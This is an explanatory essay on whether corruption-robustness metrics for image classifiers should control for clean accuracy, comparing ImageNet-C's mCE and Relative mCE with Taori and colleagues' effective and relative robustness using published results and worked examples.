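# Should robustness metrics control for accuracy?

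## How robustness to corrupted images is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label for its contents, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. Researchers then test them on photographs not used in training. A model's clean accuracy is the share of these unmodified test images that it labels correctly, and its clean error is the share it gets wrong. The usual test collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images. AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabels 43.5% of the validation images, and ResNet-50, from 2015, mislabels 23.9%.

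Photographs outside a test set are often worse than the ones in it, because lenses fog up, hands shake, and phones compress files to save space. Classifiers make more mistakes on these degraded pictures. How well a model copes with them is its corruption robustness, and there are two obvious ways to measure it. One is the model's accuracy on degraded pictures. The other is the gap between its accuracy on clean pictures and its accuracy on degraded ones. A model can beat another on one measure and lose to it on the other, and researchers disagree about which measure should be called "robustness".

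### Corruptions, natural shifts and adversaries

Corrupted test images are one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) sorts shifts by where the test images come from. A shift is synthetic if someone edited existing images to test robustness, for example by adding noise or simulated snow, and natural if all the test images are unedited. ImageNetV2, which recreates the ImageNet test set with new photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in varied scenes, are both natural shifts.

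Synthetic shifts are convenient because a researcher can apply the same blur to any picture at any strength. Every blurred picture also has a sharp original with the same correct label, so any extra mistakes must come from the blur. Natural shifts don't come with matched originals. Classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but nobody can specify exactly how the two datasets differ.

Noise and blur are also a different matter from adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly with the aim of fooling a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, corruption robustness is

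$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x))=y)\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the ordinary distribution $D$, and $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$ according to roughly how often it occurs in the world. The formula gives the probability that the classifier is right about a corrupted picture, averaged over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is often written as

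$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the picture and $b$ a small limit on its size. The minimum stands for an opponent who knows the classifier and picks the most damaging change within the limit. So corruption robustness is an average case and adversarial robustness a worst case. Fog does not know which network is looking at it.

In 2019, most robustness research in computer vision focused on adversarial attacks, and many papers used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. Speech recognition researchers, by contrast, had long tested against street noise and background chatter because such noise is everywhere and still causes errors.

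### ImageNet-C and its rules

The standard test for corruption robustness is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, first described it in a preprint, and the 2019 paper, from the ICLR conference, replaced that version. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 types of corruption by algorithm:

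- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. They range from barely visible to harsh enough to destroy most of the picture. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) puts the total at 3.75 million test pictures, since each corruption is applied to 50,000 images. Where they could, the designers also added variation within a severity, so every fog cloud is different.

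The definition above weights corruptions by how often they occur, but the benchmark averages over its 15 types with equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression. Its designers hoped that, with so many and such different types, an improvement on the whole set would indicate a general improvement.

That hope depends on a rule about training. In the 2018 preprint, Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed networks to train on ImageNet and any other data except the 75 corruptions. They repeated this rule in the 2019 text's description of the dataset, but in the protocol further on they only discouraged training on the corruptions and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done so. Researchers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and may crop and mirror training images as usual. The rule exists because the benchmark is supposed to measure how a model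 handles corruptions that are new to it. People handle these easily; for example, they can still recognise a dog through a new Instagram filter. A network trained on one corruption may learn to handle little else. Earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning a network on one kind of blur was not enough to make it cope with other kinds. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, outside the 15: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

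The rule works if researchers know what is in their training data, which was a fair assumption for ImageNet but is a poor one for collections of hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar-looking pictures. They also built a new benchmark from six distortions, such as mosaics of small unrelated pictures, that are artificial enough that they should be rare even online. On a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, LAION is about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the new benchmark. Researchers who train a model on web images can therefore break the rule unintentionally, and the model's good score may partly reflect training on similar images.

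Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight JPEG compression. In the project's README (copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms), they strongly prefer that testers use these saved files rather than generate the corruptions themselves, so that everyone evaluates on the same images.

### Corruption Error and its mean

Scoring starts with error rates. The tester runs classifier $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$ and records the share of wrong labels, $E^f_{s,c}$. Only the model's top guess counts. The tester then adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

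$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

This is the Corruption Error for type $c$, usually given as a percentage. The average over the 15 types is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

The mCE divides a model's error on each corruption type by AlexNet's error because some types are much harder than others. Averaged over severities, AlexNet gets 56.5% of pictures wrong when only the brightness has changed and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. In a plain average, the hard types would supply most of the total. Dividing by a reference model's error gives each type a roughly similar share. The reference doesn't have to be AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is just the average error.

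The choice of reference model does affect how much weight each corruption gets, though. One percentage point of error on brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise, because the reference's error rate is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses a ResNet-18 as the reference on a smaller dataset, points out that a shared reference cannot change the order of models on any single corruption. The reference can in principle change the order of their averages, if one model is better on mild corruptions and another on harsh ones.

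The name "mCE" can also cause confusion, because papers use it for two different measures. *ODF-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising degraded images, uses it for the average error without dividing by AlexNet's error rates, and warns that its figures are not comparable with those that are divided. The difference is large: ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7 with the division, but its average error is about 61% without it, calculated by multiplying its published Corruption Errors by AlexNet's error rates.

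The mCE uses AlexNet's errors to adjust for the difficulty of each corruption, but it does not adjust for the model's own error on clean images. In this sense it is a direct metric, so a model can lower it by resisting corruption better or by being a better classifier overall.

The README's leaderboard partly addresses this by including only methods that use a ResNet-50 backbone trained on ImageNet, and it lists clean error next to mCE. But models with the same architecture can still differ in clean accuracy. The two leading entries have similar mCEs, 53.6 and 56.5, but their clean errors, 24.2% and 17.9%, differ by 6.3 percentage points.

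### Relative mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich saw the issue and proposed a companion measure in the same paper, calling it "more nuanced". They ask the reader to imagine a classifier with mediocre clean accuracy that hardly gets worse when pictures degrade, and next to it a classifier with excellent clean accuracy whose errors shoot up. The mediocre one may well have the higher mCE, even though it degrades more gracefully. To capture the degradation, they subtract clean error before dividing:

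$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

The average over the 15 types is the Relative mCE. It is a controlled metric, meaning that it adjusts for clean accuracy, in this case by taking a difference.

The formula printed in the original paper lacks the inner brackets, so read literally it subtracts the clean error only once from a sum of five errors. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) includes the brackets, and the original paper's results match the version with brackets. For ResNet-50 on JPEG compression, the published value is 132, while the literal reading gives about 81.

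Subtracting the clean error can produce odd scores. A program that answers "goldfish" to every picture is wrong about 99.9% of the time on clean and corrupted images alike, so its Relative mCE is a perfect 0, while its mCE is about 129. Relative mCE can also be negative. *RECAP* (2026), which reports it for a brain-inspired classifier of handwritten digits, notes that this happens when a model does slightly better on corrupted images than on clean ones. Relative mCE is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and it makes sense to print the clean error beside it, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do.

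### A worked example

JPEG compression shows how far the two measures can diverge. AlexNet's error is 43.5% on clean images and 60.7% on JPEG-compressed ones, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9%, and its Corruption Error on JPEG is 77, meaning that its error on compressed images is 77% of AlexNet's. That is 0.77 × 60.7%, or about 46.7%. By this measure ResNet-50 is clearly better, making 14 fewer mistakes per hundred compressed images.

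Relative Corruption Error first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Compression raises AlexNet's error by 60.7 − 43.5 = 17.2 points and ResNet-50's by 46.7 − 23.9 = 22.8 points. The ratio is about 1.33, or 133%, and the published Relative Corruption Error is 132 (the small discrepancy comes from rounding in the Corruption Error of 77). So ResNet-50's error on compressed images is about a quarter lower than AlexNet's, but compression raises its error by about a third more.

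Changes in brightness produce no such conflict:

| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | Corruption Error | AlexNet rise | ResNet-50 rise | Relative Corruption Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 60.7% | 46.7% | 77 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 132 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 62 |

(The ResNet-50 errors and all the rises follow from the published scores, so their last digit is approximate.)

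On clean images, ResNet-50 improves on AlexNet by 43.5 − 23.9 = 19.6 points. Its Relative Corruption Error is above 100 exactly when it improves by less than that on corrupted images. It improves by 14.0 points on JPEG, which puts its score above 100, and by 24.3 points on brightness, which puts its score below 100. In effect, a new network counts as more robust than AlexNet under Relative mCE only if its full improvement on clean images carries over, point for point, to corrupted ones. Much of the dispute is over whether this requirement is reasonable.

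The choice of metric hardly matters when two models have equal clean error. Subtracting clean error lowers both models' corruption error by the same amount, so the two measures must rank the models the same way on any single corruption.

### From AlexNet to ResNeXt

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the benchmark to test several well-known architectures, all trained on clean ImageNet images. "BN" stands for batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network.

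| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 + BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
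| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet, and beats AlexNet on all 15 corruption types. Its Relative mCE is 105.0, compared with 100 for AlexNet, and on this measure it is worse on ten types and better on five. Averaged over the 15 types, corruption adds about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and about 37 to ResNet-50's, which is much lower on clean images.

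Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) conclude that the gains in corruption robustness are "mostly explained by accuracy improvements" and that from AlexNet to ResNet robustness "in itself has barely changed". (Taori and colleagues later developed this idea into a measure called effective robustness, which compares a model with the usual trend at its clean accuracy instead of with AlexNet.) Hendrycks and Dietterich go further in a figure caption, suggesting that robustness in itself declined. "Barely changed" seems the safer reading, because ResNet-50's relative mCE is only five points from AlexNet's, and that difference depends too much on the choice of corruptions to show a decline. Relative mCE divides a model's rise in error on each corruption by AlexNet's, so it gives heavy weight to corruptions that hardly affect AlexNet. A point of extra error on brightness counts nearly four times as much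 as a point on impulse noise. Without elastic distortion and JPEG, ResNet-50's two worst types, its average drops from 105.0 to 99.8, while without brightness and fog, its two best, it rises to about 110.

ImageNet-P, also introduced in the 2019 paper, gives another reason for caution about the phrase "in itself". It is a set of short image sequences in which a picture changes very slightly from frame to frame. The score is how often the classifier changes its answer, whether or not the answer is correct, again divided by AlexNet's figure. ResNet-50 scores 58.0 against AlexNet's 100, a big improvement over the same years in which the Relative mCE stayed about the same. Stability under tiny changes is a kind of robustness, but it is a different property from accuracy under heavy changes, and the architectures do not rank the same on both. VGG-19, for example, changes its answer less often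 than ResNet-18 but has a higher mCE.

The bottom rows of the table, from the same paper, are an exception to the "barely changed" verdict. DenseNets and ResNeXts pass information between layers along more routes than ResNets do, which the paper calls feature aggregation. ResNeXt-101 has an mCE of 62.2 and a Relative mCE of 80.1. Its clean error is only 2.9 points below ResNet-50's, far too little to account for the difference in their corruption scores. DenseNet-121 is even clearer evidence, because it is slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on both corruption measures. Within each family the larger network also did better, and the paper predicted that more depth and width might bring further gains.

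That prediction has held up. Wang and colleagues tested networks trained only on ImageNet, and one of them, the transformer MViTv2-L, had an mCE of 41.9 and a Relative mCE of 53.5, meaning that corruption added roughly half as much error as it did for AlexNet. The vision model in *DINOv3* (2025), which learned from a far larger set of images, had an mCE of 19.6 and 88.4% clean accuracy. By a rough conversion, corruption adds only about four points to its error. Some of that robustness may come from familiarity with the corruptions. But the 2019 paper's remark that "superhuman" classifiers were "decidedly subhuman" no longer describes the best models. When Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory on their artificially distorted images, the best models matched or beat the best of those people.

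Hendrycks and Dietterich drew a different conclusion from the DenseNet and ResNeXt results. These networks had reduced error only slightly on clean images but clearly improved on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich took this as evidence of "superior representations", meaning better internal descriptions of what is in a picture. They suggest that corruption robustness may be "a better way to measure future progress in representation ..." than clean error.

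This is hard to reconcile with "barely changed". If we want to measure robustness in itself, we should remove any improvement that comes from general accuracy before comparing models. This is the paper's reasoning about ten-crop classification, which averages a network's predictions over ten views of the same picture. Ten-crop classification lowers the mCE, but by no more than expected from its gain in clean accuracy, so the paper lists it among its failed attempts to improve robustness. There is much less reason to remove the effect of accuracy if we want to measure the quality of a network's representations. A network with better representations should do better on both clean and corrupted pictures, and the corrupted ones are useful because they leave more room for differences to show. ResNeXt-101 does well under either view, but VGG-19's mCE is 11 points better than AlexNet's while its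 Relative mCE is 23 points worse. The paper that introduced both measures does not settle which of them should count.

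## The case for controlling for clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues argue that "robustness measurements should control for accuracy", citing tests of 204 ImageNet models. Robustness researchers often introduce a new training method, show that it raises accuracy on a shifted test set, and conclude that it makes models more robust. Taori and colleagues found that in many such cases the model had simply become better at classifying images, including unmodified ones.

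The argument starts from the empirical premise that, among ordinary models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. On ImageNetV2, a linear fit to clean accuracy explains nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy among these models (a later section examines how well this holds elsewhere). If so, any change that raises clean accuracy should also raise shifted accuracy, even if it wasn't meant to improve robustness. A higher score on the shifted test therefore isn't enough to show that a robustness method worked. The other premise is that a robustness method should get credit only for shifted accuracy beyond what the model's clean accuracy predicts.

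The study reports accuracy on corrupted images as an average over 38 corruptions, including the 15 types in ImageNet-C. A standard ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of clean images right and 41.6% of corrupted ones. ResNet-152, a deeper network with no robustness technique, gets 78.3% and 47.8%, so depth alone adds 6.2 points on corrupted images. AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each picture to improve robustness, brings ResNet-50 to 77.5% and 50.8%. That is a gain of 9.2 points on corrupted images, but AugMix also raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points, so part of the gain is what we would expect from any equally accurate network.

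Taori and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical models, much like the pair Hendrycks and Dietterich imagined. The first has 80% accuracy on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second model has higher shifted accuracy, but the shift lowers its accuracy by 14 points and the first model's by only 5, so they call the first model more robust. They call clean accuracy a confounder, a background variable that affects the outcome and so distorts the comparison.

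The example is about which model to call robust, not which one to use. You would normally use the second, which makes fewer mistakes in both conditions. Taori and colleagues call training more accurate models "clearly useful", but they want to keep that kind of progress separate from progress on robustness.

### Effective robustness

To separate them, we need to know what shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given clean accuracy. Call this expected value $\beta(x)$, where $x$ is the clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

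$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the clean test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero. A positive value means that the model does better under the shift than its clean accuracy would suggest.

Taori and colleagues get $\beta$ by fitting a line to what they call standard models. These are networks that learned only from the usual ImageNet training set and whose designers used no robustness technique. Before fitting, they convert both accuracies with the logit function, $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The logit scale stretches out the ends of the range, so that going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. They chose it because it gave the best straight-line fits. The baseline then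 has the form

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=a\cdot\text{logit}(x)+b,$$

and converting back from the logit gives an expected accuracy in per cent.

For example, if $a=1$ and $b=-\ln 2\approx-0.69$ (invented values), the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. A model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy under the shift. A model with 90% clean accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

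The first model from the earlier comparison scores 75% where this line predicts 66.7%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. The second scores 76% where the line predicts 81.8%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points. The second model is therefore about 14 points behind the first on effective robustness, although its shifted accuracy is one point higher.

A model with zero effective robustness can still do badly under a shift, because $\rho$ measures the distance from an ordinary model, not an ideal one. People label ImageNetV2 pictures about as accurately as ImageNet pictures, so an ideal model's accuracy should not drop between the two, but the accuracy of every standard model in the study did.

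### Relative robustness

A method can raise a model's effective robustness by making the model worse. If clean accuracy falls, the expected accuracy under distribution shift falls too, so the model can exceed it with a lower score.

In the study's full results, a ResNet-50 trained on defocus-blurred images gets only 31.9% of clean images right, compared with 76.1% for the same network trained normally. Yet its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points, slightly above the +1.1 of EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the study at 88.3%. Standard models always do worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, so the blur-trained network can't be getting much more than a third of the ImageNetV2 images right, which is too few for anyone to want to use it.

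For this reason Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying a robustness method to $f$, then

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

This is just the gain in shifted accuracy, the number that robustness papers were already reporting. (It has nothing to do with Relative mCE, despite the name.) Substituting the definition of $\rho$ shows how the two measures fit together:

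$$\tau(f')=\big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big]+\big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big].$$

The left bracket is the gain in effective robustness. The right bracket is the change that the fitted line predicts from the change in clean accuracy. A method that only makes the model more accurate overall has a positive $\tau$ because of the right bracket, and deserves no credit for robustness. A method that sharply lowers clean accuracy can have a positive left bracket and still leave the model making more mistakes than before. A method therefore counts as useful only if both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are positive. Few models in the study meet this standard, and none has large values of both.

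### Fitted baselines and simpler adjustments

Relative mCE, which subtracts clean error, also relies on a baseline, but this baseline is an assumption that each point gained in clean accuracy should add a point of shifted accuracy. Some researchers instead divide shifted accuracy by clean accuracy, which assumes that the two should grow in proportion.

These assumptions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an ordinary model has 80% clean accuracy and 66.7% shifted accuracy, as on the invented line above, and we want to judge the model with 90% clean accuracy and 76% shifted accuracy.

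| Adjustment | Expected shifted accuracy at 90% clean | Verdict on a model with 76% |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract clean accuracy | 76.7% | −0.7 |
| Divide by clean accuracy | 75.0% | +1.0 |
| Fitted line | 81.8% | −5.8 |

So the same model is about average, slightly robust or clearly fragile, depending on the adjustment.

A fitted line has the advantage of basing the expectation on real models. In the study's corruption results, ResNet-50 loses 34.5 points between clean and corrupted images, while PNASNet-5, another standard model, has 82.7% clean accuracy and loses only 21.0. PNASNet-5 is far more robust by subtraction, but the other standard models with clean accuracies between 82% and 84% also lose about 20 to 25 points, so a small drop is normal at that level. A fitted line measures only how much better PNASNet-5 does than the trend.

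The way a metric controls for clean accuracy can change which model ranks higher. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images in which snow, fog or a cartoon style becomes gradually stronger. On a version of Relative mCE, where lower is better, DeiT3, a transformer, scored 0.610 and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scored 0.686. When the paper instead subtracted the accuracy predicted by a linear fit, ConvNeXt ranked higher.

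This reversal is a bit puzzling because the two models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (83.7% and 83.8%), so controlling for clean accuracy shouldn't much affect how they compare. The two calculations probably use different clean images. The relative error subtracts each model's error on generated images with no shift, while the linear fit appears to use accuracy on ImageNet photographs. If so, researchers who control for clean accuracy also have to choose a clean test set.

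*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) reports a much starker reversal. Ponnock trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes to copy a pretrained network's attention maps, which show which image regions draw on which others. He defined effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Across fifteen training runs, this ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of +0.978. When Ponnock recalculated the scores as distances from a fitted line, as in the original definition, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models were used to fit the line.

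Both results describe the same networks, which improved on shifted images with longer training, but by less than the line predicted from their improvement on clean images. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact negative values, because Ponnock ran this check after the main analysis and had at most 24 models. Their clean accuracies ranged from 82.5% to 89.3%, a narrow range for fitting a line.

Ponnock avoids the problem in the main conclusions by comparing saved versions of the networks at nearly equal clean accuracy, where ratios and fitted lines rank the models the same way. This seems to be the cleanest control where it is possible, but it requires many saved versions of each model and can't be used to compare a weak model with a strong one.

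Dividing by clean accuracy also may not remove its influence. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detection in noisy images, uses the share of clean accuracy that remains under noise because this share is supposed to be independent of absolute performance. But the study finds that the share is linearly related to accuracy, with a few outliers. It calls the share "relative robustness", though it is a different quantity from $\tau$.

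### What the 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues report testing 204 models in 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on substantially more data than the usual ImageNet training set, but these add up to only 194. Seven of the test conditions were natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and several sets of video frames.

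Changing the architecture did little for effective robustness. Newer standard networks were more accurate under shift, but by about as much as their clean accuracy predicted. Most robustness techniques did no better on the natural shifts. Extra training data was the main exception, as some of the study's results show:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
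|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 85.1 | 64.8 | +1.5 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2 | 53.5 | −0.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million Google images | 88.3 | not given | +1.1 |

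The gains from data are small. For EfficientNet-L2, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and the actual drop is 7.5. They are also unreliable, since ResNet-101 used the same 300 million images and gained nothing over the baseline. (Whether it is fair to compare models with different training data on one line is a question for a later section.)

To see whether quantity alone matters, Taori and colleagues also trained networks on less data. They cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, and in another experiment reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. This is good evidence that the measure works as designed, at least on this test, because training on a smaller random sample of the same pictures should make a model less accurate without making it unusually fragile.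 It also suggests that the gains from larger collections come from what is in them, although the experiment can't rule out that size starts to matter above ImageNet's scale.

The video tests show why the study needed relative robustness as well. Effective robustness alone would have made adversarial training look like a success. ImageNet-Vid-Robust consists of short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to the human eye. Clean accuracy is measured on one central frame. To count as correct under the shift, a model must also be right on all the similar frames nearby, up to 20. Adversarially trained models, which learn from pictures altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so they got fewer of the video sequences right than a network without adversarial training.

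The 6.7 is the average for all the adversarially trained models in the study, while the −8.5 covers only variants of ResNet-50, whose own average effective robustness was 4.3. If the original ResNet-50 lies on the line, these variants gained 4.3 points from adversarial training and lost about 12.8 through lower clean accuracy. They became steadier from frame to frame, but not by enough to make up for the accuracy they lost.

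Some methods do pass both tests on some data. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had $\rho=5.4$ and $\tau=6.3$ on the central frames of YTBB-Robust, another video set, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.2.

### From corruptions to natural shifts

Robustness techniques looked much better on corrupted images. The strongest result in the table above comes from combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which creates training pictures by running images through a network with deliberately distorted internals. The combination raised ResNet-50's corrupted accuracy by 16.7 points while its clean accuracy fell by 0.3, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Its effective robustness on corruptions was 14.2 points, compared with 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the test corruptions, a practice ImageNet-C's rules discourage.

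So some progress on corruptions remains after controlling for accuracy. Taori and colleagues question whether this progress carries over to unedited photographs. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on averaged corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The DeepAugment and AugMix network scored 14.2 points on corruptions but −0.1 on ImageNetV2.

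Testing whether robustness to corrupted images transfers to ImageNetV2 requires controlling for clean accuracy. Raw accuracy on both tests rises with clean accuracy, so the two scores would rise together across a large collection of models even if no robustness technique transferred from one test to the other. A researcher looking at the raw scores could easily mistake general improvement for transfer.

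The correlation of 0.24 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nearly all the models lie within two points of the line on ImageNetV2, which leaves little variation to correlate with. The results on other natural shifts are mixed. The correlation was about zero on ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 on the central frames of the two video sets. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it was 0.35 overall and 0.76 among models with non-adversarial robustness techniques. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix also added about 10 points of effective robustness there. I think corruption robustness carries over to some natural shifts and not to others, and you can't tell which from an average over many corruptions.

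Taori and colleagues themselves allow that particular corruptions may be better predictors than the average. Effective robustness to brightness changes, for example, had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2, so the correlation doesn't show how to improve robustness. They also say they don't want their results to discourage research on corruptions.

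### Objections from the reviewers

The paper by Taori and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. According to the meta-review, all the reviewers appreciated how comprehensive the study was. They objected mostly to the choice of tests and to how the study controlled for accuracy, not to the decision to control for it.

One reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper called the fitted baseline "rather cumbersome". It requires results from a large collection of models, whereas mCE requires only AlexNet's published error rates. The reviewer accepted the reasons for controlling for accuracy but saw no proof that the baseline was the best way to do it, and asked what researchers should do when a line doesn't fit.

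Taori and colleagues had already encountered such a case with ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 get almost none of these photographs right. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The researchers therefore fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

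Another reviewer agreed that the objection was valid but didn't think it counted against the method. Future researchers can be expected to look at their data before fitting a line, and a bad fit may even help them spot an interesting new benchmark. On ImageNet-A, for example, the bend in the trend showed how selecting pictures by one model's mistakes affects a test. In the conference version, Taori and colleagues note that on other shifts the baseline may follow a different trend and may depend on factors besides clean accuracy, such as architecture.

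That answer is reasonable for a research study, but less so for a leaderboard. The definition of effective robustness works with any baseline that describes ordinary models well, so two labs can choose different baselines and publish different scores for the same model. They can also disagree about which models are ordinary. In Ponnock's check, the correlation stayed negative but moved from −0.56 to −0.85 when the set of models in the fit changed.

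The first reviewer also pointed out that relative robustness needs a starting model, and that the paper doesn't specify how to choose one. The choice is easy for a training method, because you can compare the same network with and without it, as Taori and colleagues do for variants of ResNet-50. But if the proposed improvement is a new architecture, there may be no earlier version to compare it with, and I don't see a good general solution. You can still measure effective robustness in that case, but the requirement that both measures be positive has no clear meaning.

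The same reviewer complained that the paper didn't discuss how its measures relate to mCE and Relative mCE, and the main text of the conference version still doesn't. This is a gap, since Relative mCE was an earlier attempt to solve the same problem. The reviewer did see one important difference, and praised the new measures as the first way to control for clean accuracy without needing clean and corrupted versions of each picture. Natural shifts have no such pairs, so one test set may be harder than the other. A fitted line accounts for that difference in the expected score.

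The reviewer who defended the fitting method also disputed the use of ImageNetV2 as the main example. The reviewer thought at first that quirks in how researchers collected the pictures explained almost all of the drop in accuracy. Evidence that people do as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original ImageNet softened that view, but the reviewer still preferred ObjectNet, which would have made the link with corruption robustness look even weaker.

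### Recent uses of the idea

Researchers outside image classification have made the same case with simpler formulas. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) argues that accuracy alone can't show whether a training method brings an overall improvement or better generalisation under shift. The study compares 40 speech models before and after a change in training, using two scores. The first adds the change in clean accuracy to the change in shifted accuracy. The second measures how much the gap between clean and shifted accuracy has shrunk, so a method that halves every model's gap scores 1. A method that raises both accuracies by the same amount does well on the first score and gets zero on the second. Like $\rho$ and $\tau$, the two scores separate robustness from usefulness, but the second is based on the raw drop in accuracy, so it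 assumes that each point gained in clean accuracy should add a point under shift.

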